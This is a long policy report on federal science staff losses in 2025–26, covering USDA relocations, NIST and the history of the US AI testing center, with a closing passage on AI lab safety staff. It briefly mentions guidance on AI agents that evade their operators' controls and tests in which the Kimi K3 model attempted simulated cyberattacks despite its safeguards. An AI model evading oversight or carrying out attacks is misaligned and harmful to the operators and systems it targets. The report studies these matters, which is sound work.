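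Science also subtracted hires from departures at 14 research-heavy agencies. Those agencies lost 11 people with these doctorates for each one they hired, a net loss of 4,224. More than 1,100 people with such doctorates left NIH, up from 421 in 2024. NSF's net loss was 205 people, or 40 percent of its doctoral staff, a larger share than it lost from its workforce as a whole.

Some accounts have confused the two counts. The advocacy group Stand Up For Science (2026) attributed a loss of 106,636 years of federal experience to the 14 agencies, while *U.S. Government Loses Over 10,000 STEM Ph.D. Holders in Historic Exodus* attributes it to all the doctoral staff who left the government. That article contains misprints, but arithmetic supports it on this point. The loss averages 10.5 years each for the 10,109 people who left across the government, but an implausible 25 years each for the 4,224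 who left the 14 agencies.

The same article reports that 4,576 doctoral staff left in the first 11 months of 2024, with a combined 48,304 years of experience, or about 10.5 years each, as in 2025. The government lost more than twice as much experience in 2025 because more people left.

### Why the Partnership's figure is so much larger

The Partnership for Public Service reports that federal science agencies lost 117,840 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, a fall of 14 percent. The seven agencies in the first table lost only about 16,000 to 19,000. Both figures can be right because the Partnership counts everyone who works at a much longer list of agencies, including the National Park Service, the Forest Service and the agencies that inspect food. Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026) described the 118,000 as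 employees "working in scientific fields", but many were park rangers, inspectors and office staff.

Comparing September with February also inflates the total, because parks and forests employ more seasonal workers in September. According to OPM's data, the Forest Service and the Park Service together shrank by about 11,400 people between September and December 2024, before President Trump took office. Seasonal departures probably explain most of that decline, which makes up almost a tenth of the Partnership's total.

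*The Unraveling of Public Science*, an earlier study by the Partnership for Public Service, counted 94,999 losses up to December 2025. The Partnership appears to have added agencies for the later study, since the percentages imply that coverage rose from about 800,000 employees to about 840,000. The difference of 23,000 between the two totals therefore doesn't show how many more people left in the two months between them. The Partnership's figures show how widely the cuts spread, but they are a poor measure of lost scientific expertise.

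### The administration's reasons and Congress's response

The administration and its supporters say the cuts were necessary to reduce wasteful spending, according to E&E News' *Trump slashed 95,000 jobs across science agencies*. Chris Edwards, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, estimated that the cuts across the government save about $41 billion a year, or just over 2 percent of the federal deficit, Columbia Gorge News reported. Administrative and management staff were the largest group to leave the science agencies, which gives some support to the argument about waste. The offer of paid leave was also gentler than a layoff and let people who wanted to leave do so on good terms.

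Its weakness as a way of saving money is that employees largely chose who left. Managers could refuse some applications, but an agency that relies on volunteers may lose teams it needs more than the ones it keeps. The cuts also departed from the administration's published plans. The president's budget for 2026 proposed a 1 percent increase in staff at the Commerce Department, which had lost 14 percent by November 2025, and a 9 percent cut at the Energy Department, which had lost 15 percent. These comparisons come from *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, a critical analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank.

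Congress largely rejected the administration's proposed 2026 budget cuts for the science agencies and mostly preserved funding for NASA's science programs, which the president had wanted to halve, according to Government Executive's *Nearly 95k science employees left government as Trump downsized agency workforces*. The president asked for a 57 percent cut at NSF, but lawmakers drafted a bill that cut 3 percent.

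Money alone did not bring the staff back. With a 3 percent smaller budget and 32.5 percent fewer people, NSF would have about 44 percent more money for each employee to oversee. An agency in that position can give out fewer, larger grants or check each one less carefully. Congress can require minimum staffing in its funding laws, and considered doing so for the National Weather Service, but it has seldom set a binding number.

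### Rehiring

Agencies brought some people back in 2025. The CDC recalled about 400 employees it had laid off in April and reversed hundreds of its October layoffs within a day. GAO could not count such cases across the government because the available data did not separate returning employees from new ones.

There is little evidence of broader rehiring in 2026. NASA has the clearest plans, but converting contractors into civil servants will raise its official headcount without adding anyone to its teams. Its two-year recruits would add people, but NASA would need more than 3,700 additional employees to return to its December 2024 size.

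## How long lost expertise takes to rebuild

An agency that has replaced everyone it lost may still need years to do the same work as well, because new staff take time to learn it, and headcounts don't measure this delay. Two years after a pair of Agriculture Department research agencies moved to Kansas City in 2019, their staff numbers were recovering, but the number of employees with more than two years' experience at the agencies was still falling. Some agencies do well even though they deliberately replace their experts every few years. The harm from turnover therefore depends on what the departing staff knew and whether anyone else knows it.

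### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory team has 100 members, of whom 76 are proficient and 24 are in training, which lasts three years. In a normal year, eight proficient members leave, eight trainees qualify and eight new people join. Suppose 25 proficient members leave in year 1 instead of eight, and a two-year hiring freeze follows. When the freeze ends, the team hires 20, 20 and 17 people over the next three years, then eight a year.

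| Year | Leave | Join | Proficient | In training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 8 | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 59 | 16 | 75 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 59 | 8 | 67 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 59 | 20 | 79 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 51 | 40 | 91 |
| 5 | 8 | 17 | 43 | 57 | 100 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Headcount is back to 100 in year 5, but only 43 members are proficient, the fewest at any point. In years 4 and 5, experienced members keep leaving and nobody becomes proficient to replace them, because the people who would have done so were never hired. The team doesn't have 76 proficient members again until year 8.

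The two-year hiring freeze costs the team about as many proficient members as the departures do. The departures cut the number from 76 to 59, and the freeze cuts it further, to 43. If the team had kept hiring eight people a year and made up the shortfall in year 3, it would never have had fewer than 59 proficient members and would have recovered by year 6.

Recovery takes longer if the work is harder to learn. If training lasts five years, a normal team has 60 proficient members and 40 trainees. With the same departures and hiring as in the table, headcount still recovers in year 5, but the number of proficient members falls until year 7, when it reaches 27. It returns to 60 in year 10.

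The example leaves out some things that would change the result. Training might take longer than three years, because a normal team has about three proficient members for each trainee, while in year 5 trainees outnumber proficient members. But fewer than eight people might leave each year once the group is much smaller. If the same share of proficient members left each year instead, their number would fall no lower than about 50. An agency could also avoid much of the delay by hiring people who already know the work, if such people exist.

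### The move to Kansas City

The 2019 relocation of two US Department of Agriculture (USDA) agencies provides rare data to compare with this pattern. The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mostly economists, who study subjects such as farm trade and food safety. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards research grants, mainly to universities. In June 2019 USDA announced that most of the agencies' Washington posts would move to Kansas City, and gave staff until the end of September to move or leave.

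Most of the USDA employees asked to relocate declined and left, though estimates of the share differ. By the July deadline for replying, 145 employees had agreed to move and 250 had declined or not answered, according to NPR's *Future of key farming research uncertain* (2019). The Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020) puts the share who left at about 75 percent, and the employees' union puts it at 85 percent. Some people who accepted in July may have changed their minds, which would explain why the later figures are higher.

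GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) counted permanent full-time staff at the end of each fiscal year (September 30). The table adds GAO's counts for the two agencies together.

| End of fiscal year | All staff | Staff with more than two years at the agency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 561 | 465 | 83% |
| 2019 | 407 | 342 | 84% |
| 2020 | 376 | 144 | 38% |
| 2021 | 492 | 134 | 27% |

In fiscal year 2021 the agencies gained 116 people overall, while the number with more than two years' service fell by another ten. Years 3 to 5 of the worked example show the same pattern. By June 2022 the agencies had 608 permanent staff, more than before the move. They had hired about 450 people since the move, according to Federal News Network.

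Length of service is an imperfect measure of expertise. An economist who joined ERS after 20 years at a university would count as inexperienced, while someone who had learned little in three years at NIFA would count as experienced. The figures therefore measure the loss of knowledge about the agencies better than the loss of skill in economics or grant-making.

#### What happened to the work

ERS produced fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal years 2019 and 2020. The number of economic reports fell by half, according to WNYC's *USDA Research Agencies 'Decimated' By Forced Move*. But ERS kept up its short-term farm market forecasts because the law requires them and the agency prioritized them, so the damage did not show in those forecasts.

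At NIFA, the median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. Grants that universities receive under a formula were about two months late. None of the 2020 grants had received a payment by the end of March, but in the previous three years between a third and nearly all had received one by then. NIFA had lost seven of its eight budget staff in fiscal year 2019 and had to borrow five people from another USDA agency. Losing seven budget staff could therefore delay hundreds of grants, even though they were a tiny part of the workforce.

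Output at ERS and NIFA recovered faster than staff experience. In fiscal year 2021, ERS published about as many research reports as it had in the years before the move. NIFA processed grant proposals due in fiscal year 2020 faster than those due in any of the previous five years. These results challenge the pessimistic reading of the worked example, because only about a quarter of the agencies' staff had been there for more than two years.

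This is probably partly because many recruits arrived with the skills they needed. ERS had 168 economists at the end of fiscal year 2021, three more than before the move. NIFA had 29 grants management specialists, up from 17, which may have helped it process proposals faster than before. GAO also notes that rules, budget delays and contractor support affect processing times.

However, GAO measured the number of reports and the speed of grants, not whether the work was as good as before. ERS research reports can take up to two years, so staff who had since left may have started some of those published in 2021. A new grant officer may also process proposals quickly without knowing which lines of research have already failed. The evidence supports a recovery in the amount of work within about two years, but not necessarily in its quality.

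The agencies also needed experienced people to rebuild. They had 70 managers and supervisors a year before the move and 45 a year after it, and officials told GAO that there were too few managers to help make hiring decisions. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote posts between August 2021 and May 2022, and its officials said such jobs seemed to attract more candidates. The recovery therefore depended partly on dropping the requirement to live in Kansas City.

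#### Did the move save money?

USDA had good reasons to consider leaving Washington, where rents and salaries are high. It expected to save about $300 million over 15 years and to recruit more easily from universities in farming regions. But GAO found that USDA's analysis left out the cost of losing employees and implicitly assumed that none would leave. The Agricultural and Applied Economics Association estimated that, including the value of lost research, the move would instead cost between $83 million and $182 million. That estimate is much less certain than a saving in rent because it puts a price on research that nobody had yet done, but USDA was clearly wrong to assume that everyone would move.

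GAO made eight recommendations, including that both agencies write plans for future staffing and for replacing key people. All eight were still open in March 2025, according to GAO.

### The 2026 relocations

In April 2026 USDA (2026) announced that it would move more ERS and NIFA posts from Washington to Kansas City. It also planned to move posts that had since spread across the country back to Kansas City. This would undo some of the flexibility that had helped the agencies recover. USDA argued that the changes would simplify its organization and bring researchers closer to farmers and agricultural universities.

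In its 2026 statement *Forced USDA Relocation Threatens Agricultural Economy and Research*, the researchers' union, AFGE Local 3403, said that 76 percent of affected employees did not intend to move. The union opposes the relocation, and its survey may have attracted people who felt strongly about it. The figure is plausible, though, because it is close to the share who left in 2019. Heckman and Newhouse's *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* (2026) reports that USDA had not studied how many people might leave, although its internal data showed that it was preparing for substantial turnover.

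The plan also included closing the Beltsville Agricultural Research Center in Maryland, where scientists have worked on crop diseases, livestock pests and food safety since 1910. USDA said many of the center's more than 400 buildings were outdated or underused, and expensive to maintain. It first planned to empty the site over several years to avoid disrupting research, but sped up the move in spring 2026, according to KBIA's *This USDA lab has studied threats to food and farms for decades* (2026). In June and July, scientists received letters telling them to report to new laboratories by September 21 or October 5.

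Manan Sharma, a microbiologist who had worked at Beltsville for more than 20 years, took a job in the private sector instead. His unit studied how dangerous bacteria reach fruit and vegetables through soil and water. He told KBIA that his research felt "incomplete". The original timetable would have given scientists like him a better chance to finish experiments or train a successor.

#### The October order

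On October 13, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal district court in northern California halted much of the USDA reorganization in a case brought by unions, advocacy groups and local governments. His order blocked the relocation of about 2,600 employees, according to *A judge just put USDA's employee relocation plans on ice* (Heckman, 2026).

Judge Chhabria relied on spending law instead of civil service law, which generally lets an agency dismiss someone who refuses a genuine reassignment. Congress had barred USDA from "reprogramming" its money, which means using it for purposes Congress didn't intend when it provided the funds. National Law Review's *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization* (2026) explains that the ban covered closing Agricultural Research Service laboratories, opening new offices with at least five staff and cutting personnel by at least 10 percent. The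 law allowed exceptions if the House and Senate appropriations committees approved, but the judge held, and neither side disputed, that Congress can't give its committees that power. USDA therefore needs Congress to change the law or let it lapse.

Spending restrictions like these can protect a whole team, which dismissal rules seldom do. But they run only through December 11, 2026, according to WFIU/WTIU News' *Federal judge pauses USDA reorganization that includes Indianapolis hub* (2026), and Congress can choose not to renew them. The order came after the reporting dates in the Beltsville letters. It doesn't require people who have already moved to return, and it can't restore the knowledge lost when others resigned.

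The government has appealed. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said the department was still "full-bore ahead" with the reorganization, according to AP's *Agriculture secretary says agency is “full-bore ahead” on Forest Service reorganization*. In a later filing, the government asked Chhabria to lift the order, arguing that it was preventing USDA from filling important posts. These included 25 wildfire management jobs and the directors of ten of the Forest Service's 14 avalanche centers, according to AGDAILY's *USDA presses judge to lift the stay blocking 2,600 relocations*. If the order does block ordinary voluntary transfers, that is a serious problem, but the judge could narrow it to allow those transfers while still blocking the forced moves.

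### NIST's cryptography work

NIST's Computer Security Division lost far fewer people than ERS and NIFA, but some of those it lost were unusually senior. The division sets standards for cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data secret and prove who sent it. It has also led the search for post-quantum cryptography, methods that should withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

The division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and lost more than 20 percent of them within a few months, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Some took the government's offer of paid leave, and others accepted early retirement or a payment to leave. Those who left included the division's chief, Matthew Scholl, and two group heads, David Ferraiolo and Tim Hall, whose group handled security testing and validation.

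The damage to NIST's cryptography work was smaller than these departures suggest. The cryptography team lost one person, David Cooper, and a person familiar with the division described those who remained as "very solid". The team also worked with many outside researchers. NIST had published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, before the departures, and companies could keep using them despite the staff losses.

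When Scholl left, the division lost someone who knew which officials must support a standard and how to persuade them. That knowledge is harder to replace than the ability to check a standard's mathematics, which a new cryptographer can do. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, credited the division, and Scholl in particular, with getting government leaders to take the quantum threat seriously when few others were paying attention. Scholl's deputy, Jon Boyens, became acting chief, which probably preserved some knowledge of how to win officials' support.

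Reese expected NIST to produce less research that companies could use, and a former NIST official called the departures "massive". These informed predictions were made soon after people left and don't show that any standard was delayed or weakened. A better test would compare how long NIST took to finish standards, answer technical questions and validate products before and after 2025. Even that could miss an error in a new standard, which might take years to be discovered.

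### Planned turnover at DARPA and NSF

Losing experienced staff does not always harm an agency's research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has about 100 program managers, who choose and oversee its projects and usually stay for only three to five years. Yet the high-risk military technology it has funded includes the network that became the internet and early work on stealth aircraft.

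NSF also uses planned turnover. It borrows many of the scientists who run its grant programs from universities, normally for no more than four years. They are known as rotators, and most remain employees of their universities while at NSF. They know which questions in their field are current because they recently worked on them, and they take what they learn about government back to their universities.

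If 100 DARPA program managers serve four years each, 25 leave in a normal year. In the worked example, one year with that many departures, followed by a hiring freeze, set the team back until year 8. DARPA can lose this many every year because it promptly hires replacements who already know their subject. If newcomers need six months to learn how the agency works, about 12 of the 100 are still learning at any time, compared with 75 if they needed three years of training.

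Other people also provide continuity. Universities and companies do most of DARPA's research under contract, so they keep the technical knowledge when a program manager leaves. Support contractors often assist several managers in turn. At NSF, rotators work alongside permanent program officers and administrators, and outside scientists review the proposals. Most of the work at both agencies consists of projects with an end date, which makes it easier to divide among people with limited terms.

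Turnover can improve this kind of work. A new manager has less reason to keep funding a predecessor's failing project, and an agency that hires every year can move into new fields without waiting for someone to retire. Turnover therefore partly addresses the complaint that career officials become attached to existing programs. Short terms can also create conflicts of interest, because a rotator may have to judge proposals from people who will soon be colleagues or competitors again. NSF has rules for such conflicts.

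DARPA also has generous funding, special hiring powers and unusual freedom to back ideas that may fail, so its record doesn't prove that short terms caused its success. But it does show that an agency can do excellent technical work without keeping its experts for decades, as long as it plans for their departure and can attract good replacements.

### Which knowledge survives

| Kind of knowledge | Where it is kept | What happens when an expert leaves |
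|---|---|---|
| General scientific skill | Universities and companies | The agency can hire it back if it pays and recruits well |
| Standards, software and test procedures | Documents and code | They remain usable, though harder to revise |
| Results of contracted research | The organizations doing the work | Most of it survives while the contracts continue |
| Reasons for past decisions | Staff and incomplete records | Much of it fades unless someone writes it down |
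| How to run a particular instrument or long experiment | The people who run it | The agency often loses it unless a successor has trained with them |
| Trust and working relationships | Particular people | A successor has to build them again |

Rotation works best for the kinds of knowledge in the first three rows. ERS could replace economists because universities train them, and NIST's published standards did not depend on who stayed. The last three rows are mostly tacit knowledge, which an agency is more likely to lose. A microbiologist who reads Sharma's published papers may not learn which farmers will allow tests on their land.

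Written records are less useful than they might seem, because experts don't always know which details a successor will need. Working together for a few months gives the successor a chance to ask. DARPA's staggered rotation makes this possible, since only a quarter of its managers leave at a time. By contrast, NIFA's budget office had one experienced person left to explain the work to seven newcomers.

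An agency can hire people on short terms for a defined project but may still need permanent staff for work that takes years to learn. For example, a specialist on a two-year NASA Force term could design a new sensor but would leave before finishing the three years of training required by the team in the worked example.

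## The US government's AI testing center under two administrations

The Commerce Department's AI testing center was less than 15 months old when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so it had no long-serving experts to lose. Its staff evaluate the most advanced AI models, mainly for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and write guidance on how to test them. In three years the center has had three names and at least four heads. Most of its technical work has continued, but the White House has gained much more control over what it publishes and whom its leaders answer to.

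### Founding and staff

The Commerce Department created the center as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. Congress has funded it but has never passed a law establishing it, so an administration can rename or redirect it, or replace its leaders, without a vote. Companies work with it voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help develop its guidelines, but Elon Musk's AI businesses did not, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, but the institute survived as a unit of NIST.

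Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House. In early 2025 most of the staff were recent hires still on probation. No public breakdown appears to show how many held permanent, term or excepted service appointments. The White House seems to favor short stays. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said such people could easily earn more in the private sector.

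### The feared firings of February 2025

NIST director Laurie Locascio left at the start of 2025, and Kelly announced her departure in early February. Neither exit was unusual at a change of president. On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15 percent of its staff. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its program to support the US chip industry. Axios described the institute as "gutted", and Meyer wrote that the cuts "may prove fatal" to it.

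The worst of these forecasts did not come true. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department appears to have published how many institute staff NIST dismissed, and the figures for NIST's overall staff losses in 2025 don't show how many of those who left worked at the institute.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the center's best-known experts, became head of AI safety under Biden and still held the job in July 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that many people considered the center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. This is good evidence that the firings did not empty the institute, though it could still have lost several testers.

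### A new name and mission

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained inside NIST. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) described the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

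After the institute was renamed, its staff kept measuring what models could do and how well their safeguards worked, but its public reports shifted from American models to Chinese ones. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of models that Anthropic and OpenAI were about to release. In September 2025, the renamed center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security, and it warned about censorship.

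The emphasis on China matched the administration's priorities. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the center to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate".

### Two directors leave within three months

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the center's head and lasted four days. According to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk cited, the White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Commerce officials told Mitchell that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department chose someone else. Both accounts could be true, since the department did not explain why it changed its mind.

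The episode could make the job harder to fill. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and many people who know how to test them have worked for those companies. If the White House rules out anyone from a company it is quarreling with, it will have far fewer qualified candidates.

The department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on July 20, about three months later. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by early November. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also led the center in an acting role since July.

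### The halt in public reports

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models. The order did not include the testing center, which already did similar work. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials then told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the order. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. White House officials had also made the center take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Musk's AI company. The center continued its internal testing.

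Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers, and foreign governments would learn what US testers can detect. But much of a report can be published without giving away methods of attack. In a letter of June 26, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on its findings.

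In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the halt. Khanna (2026) also objected that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship. The White House had asked for research on both a year earlier, so the halt appears to have cut off some findings the administration wanted.

#### What the center still published

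The center released at least one model evaluation and several other technical documents after June. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* was therefore too broad when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Two joint reports with the British institute | Anthropic and OpenAI models, before release |
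| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models | Performance, cost, security and censorship |
| May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability, about eight months behind leading US models |
| July 2026 | Joint report with the British institute on Kimi K3 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| October 2026 | Guidance with the NSA and CISA | How developers should handle AI agents that evade their operators' controls |
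| October 2026 | DualChem, which the company Scale AI released | A 600-question test of chemistry knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses |
| November 2026 | Draft guidance on "uplift" | How to measure the help that AI gives its users |

The table leaves out some guidance and research, such as work on the statistics of AI evaluation. The eight-month estimate comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. NIST's draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

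The Kimi K3 report shows how quickly the center could still work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on July 16, and the two institutes published their findings a week later, before Moonshot was due to make the model freely downloadable. In their simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

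The testers also had Kimi K3 try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) calls these results preliminary because the testers had run only a few tests.

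None of the documents after June was a report on an American model. The halt may have changed less than it seems, because the center had mostly published evaluations of Chinese models since 2025. Still, the public now has few ways to learn what government testers think of the most capable systems, nearly all of which are American.

### Reporting to the White House

In the fall of 2026 the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI, and the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On October 12 The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA, a White House official told the site that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the change was needed.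 On November 8 AP cited two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals, in reporting that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

Neither report establishes that the three officials have formally moved. But a senior Commerce official also told The Information that six months earlier, around April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. If so, Cairncross already shared control of the center when he told it to stop publishing.

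#### The case for closeness

Supporters of the new arrangement argue that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's limited role in decisions about Anthropic's models supports their argument. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of the company's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, then lifted them after about two weeks. The center seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which depended mostly on a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. Testers who worked alongside those advisers might have had more influence.

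Britain offers some support for this view. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judged the institute more influential across government than the American center. But the institute also has far more money and staff, so its influence can't be credited only to its closeness to the prime minister.

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, saw a broader push to treat model safety as a matter of national security and executive secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. There is much stronger evidence of control over publication, and an altered finding would be hard to detect if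 it were not published.

Closeness could therefore help the center influence a president who wants accurate warnings, but it would also make unwelcome warnings easier for a president to keep private. Moving three senior people out of a small unit would also leave junior testers with less time around the colleagues who could train them.

### Money and a possible statute

Congress gave the center $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026. AP put this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Transformer reported a smaller gap, with the British budget almost six times the American one, because it counted a $10 million loan to the center from a government technology fund. Spread over two years, the loan raises the center's funding to about $15 million a year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also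 has more than three times as many staff, so it spends nearly twice as much per person.

A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the center in law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment in committee for that amount but withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Kratsios has also said the center would benefit from more resources, so increased funding is one of the few points on which the White House and both parties broadly agree.

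The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This improves the chances of a larger bill, but may not make the president more likely to sign it. Five Democratic senators have also asked for a law governing how the government tests models and restricts access to them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

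A statute would stop a president from abolishing the center by order. It would do less to prevent a repeat of the events of 2026, because a center established by statute can still have an acting head and unpublished reports. Congress would have to set rules for removing the director and publishing reports to prevent those problems.

### People, knowledge, authority and access

| Part of continuity | Record since January 2025 |
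|---|---|
| People | Unstable leadership, but a working technical team |
| Knowledge | Mostly kept, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Authority | Weak from the start and weaker since June 2026 |
| Access | Good, but dependent on companies' consent |

The center's staffing is hard to assess because it publishes no regular staff count. AP reported departures without giving a number. The center's leadership has changed repeatedly, which may have made recruitment harder.

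Long projects are the best available evidence that the center kept its knowledge. It announced its agreement with Scale AI in February 2025, and their first test appeared in October 2026, after the center had changed its name twice and its leader several times. Scale AI ran the test on about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The center's work with Britain also continued from 2024 to 2026. A team that had lost its methods or working relationships would have struggled to sustain either project, although the public can't judge the quality of the center's unpublished tests.

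The center's greatest weakness is its lack of authority. No company or agency has a legal duty to act on its findings. The White House also left it out when naming the agencies behind Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. But the center helped write the October guidance with the NSA and CISA, so security agencies still use its expertise.

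The center's staff also have less written protection against interference. On August 19, 2026, the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, which covers NIST. It deleted commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, warned that the change opened the way to partisan influence over the department's data. That is a fair concern, but the ban was never a strong defense, because the department could rewrite the policy by itself. The ban was still in force in June and did not prevent the halt in reports.

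The center's access to companies' models has held up best. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the center since the Biden administration. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the center and its British partner tested American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary users can't do. During the export control dispute, Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested the company's safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Without a published report, outsiders can rely only on Anthropic's account of the researchers' findings.

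Companies can also withdraw this access, since the testing is voluntary. In his June order, Trump asked them to submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The administration finished a framework for this testing but did not make it public. It later refused to give key documents about the framework to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. For now, access depends heavily on the companies' own interest in having a capable government tester. OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve the center's powers and called for giving it more resources.

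### The battery additive affair of 1953

In 1953, an earlier commerce secretary tried to remove the head of NIST, the testing center's parent institution, over a test result. NIST was then called the National Bureau of Standards, and its director was Allen Astin, a physicist whom President Truman had appointed. The bureau had tested AD-X2, a powder that its maker, Jess Ritchie, sold as a way to extend the life of car batteries, and found that it did not work. Ritchie complained to members of Congress that the government was destroying a small business.

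In March 1953 Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's commerce secretary, forced Astin to resign. Weeks argued that the bureau had given too little weight to the marketplace, where many customers were satisfied. Their opinions were weak evidence, because few had compared a treated battery with an identical untreated one. But Weeks also relied on tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited by Ritchie's supporters, that seemed to favor the powder.

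Scientists and newspapers protested, and hundreds of the bureau's staff reportedly considered resigning. Weeks let Astin stay temporarily in April, and permanently later that year. A National Academy of Sciences committee found that the bureau's tests were sound and the powder had no merit. Astin led the bureau until 1969.

The president could dismiss Astin at will, so civil service law did not protect him. He kept his job because removing him became too difficult. The bureau did important weapons research, so the government could not easily risk a mass resignation. Outside laboratories could also buy the powder and repeat the tests, and the academy was prestigious enough to settle the argument.

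Burns had none of these advantages. He had been in the job for four days, so he had no findings to defend and his staff had little time to rally behind him. The reported objection was to his former employer, which no scientific committee could rule on. The center itself has more support, from both parties and from some of the companies it tests, but by early December that support had not restored its reports on American models. A national academy could still review the center's methods, as one did in 1953, but it would need the government to release the results and the companies to provide the models.

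## Whether a state AI lab's safety staff could survive a hostile administration

Unlike the AI testing center, which examines companies' models, a state AI lab would build its own, so its safety staff would have to report problems with their employer's main project. No such lab exists in the United States, but existing law and recent cases give a rough idea of how quickly a hostile administration, one that wants to stop, weaken or hide safety work, could act against 200 safety staff. They would probably lose their influence before their jobs. Whoever employed them, an administration could within hours cut off their access to the models they test, but removing all 200 could take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year.

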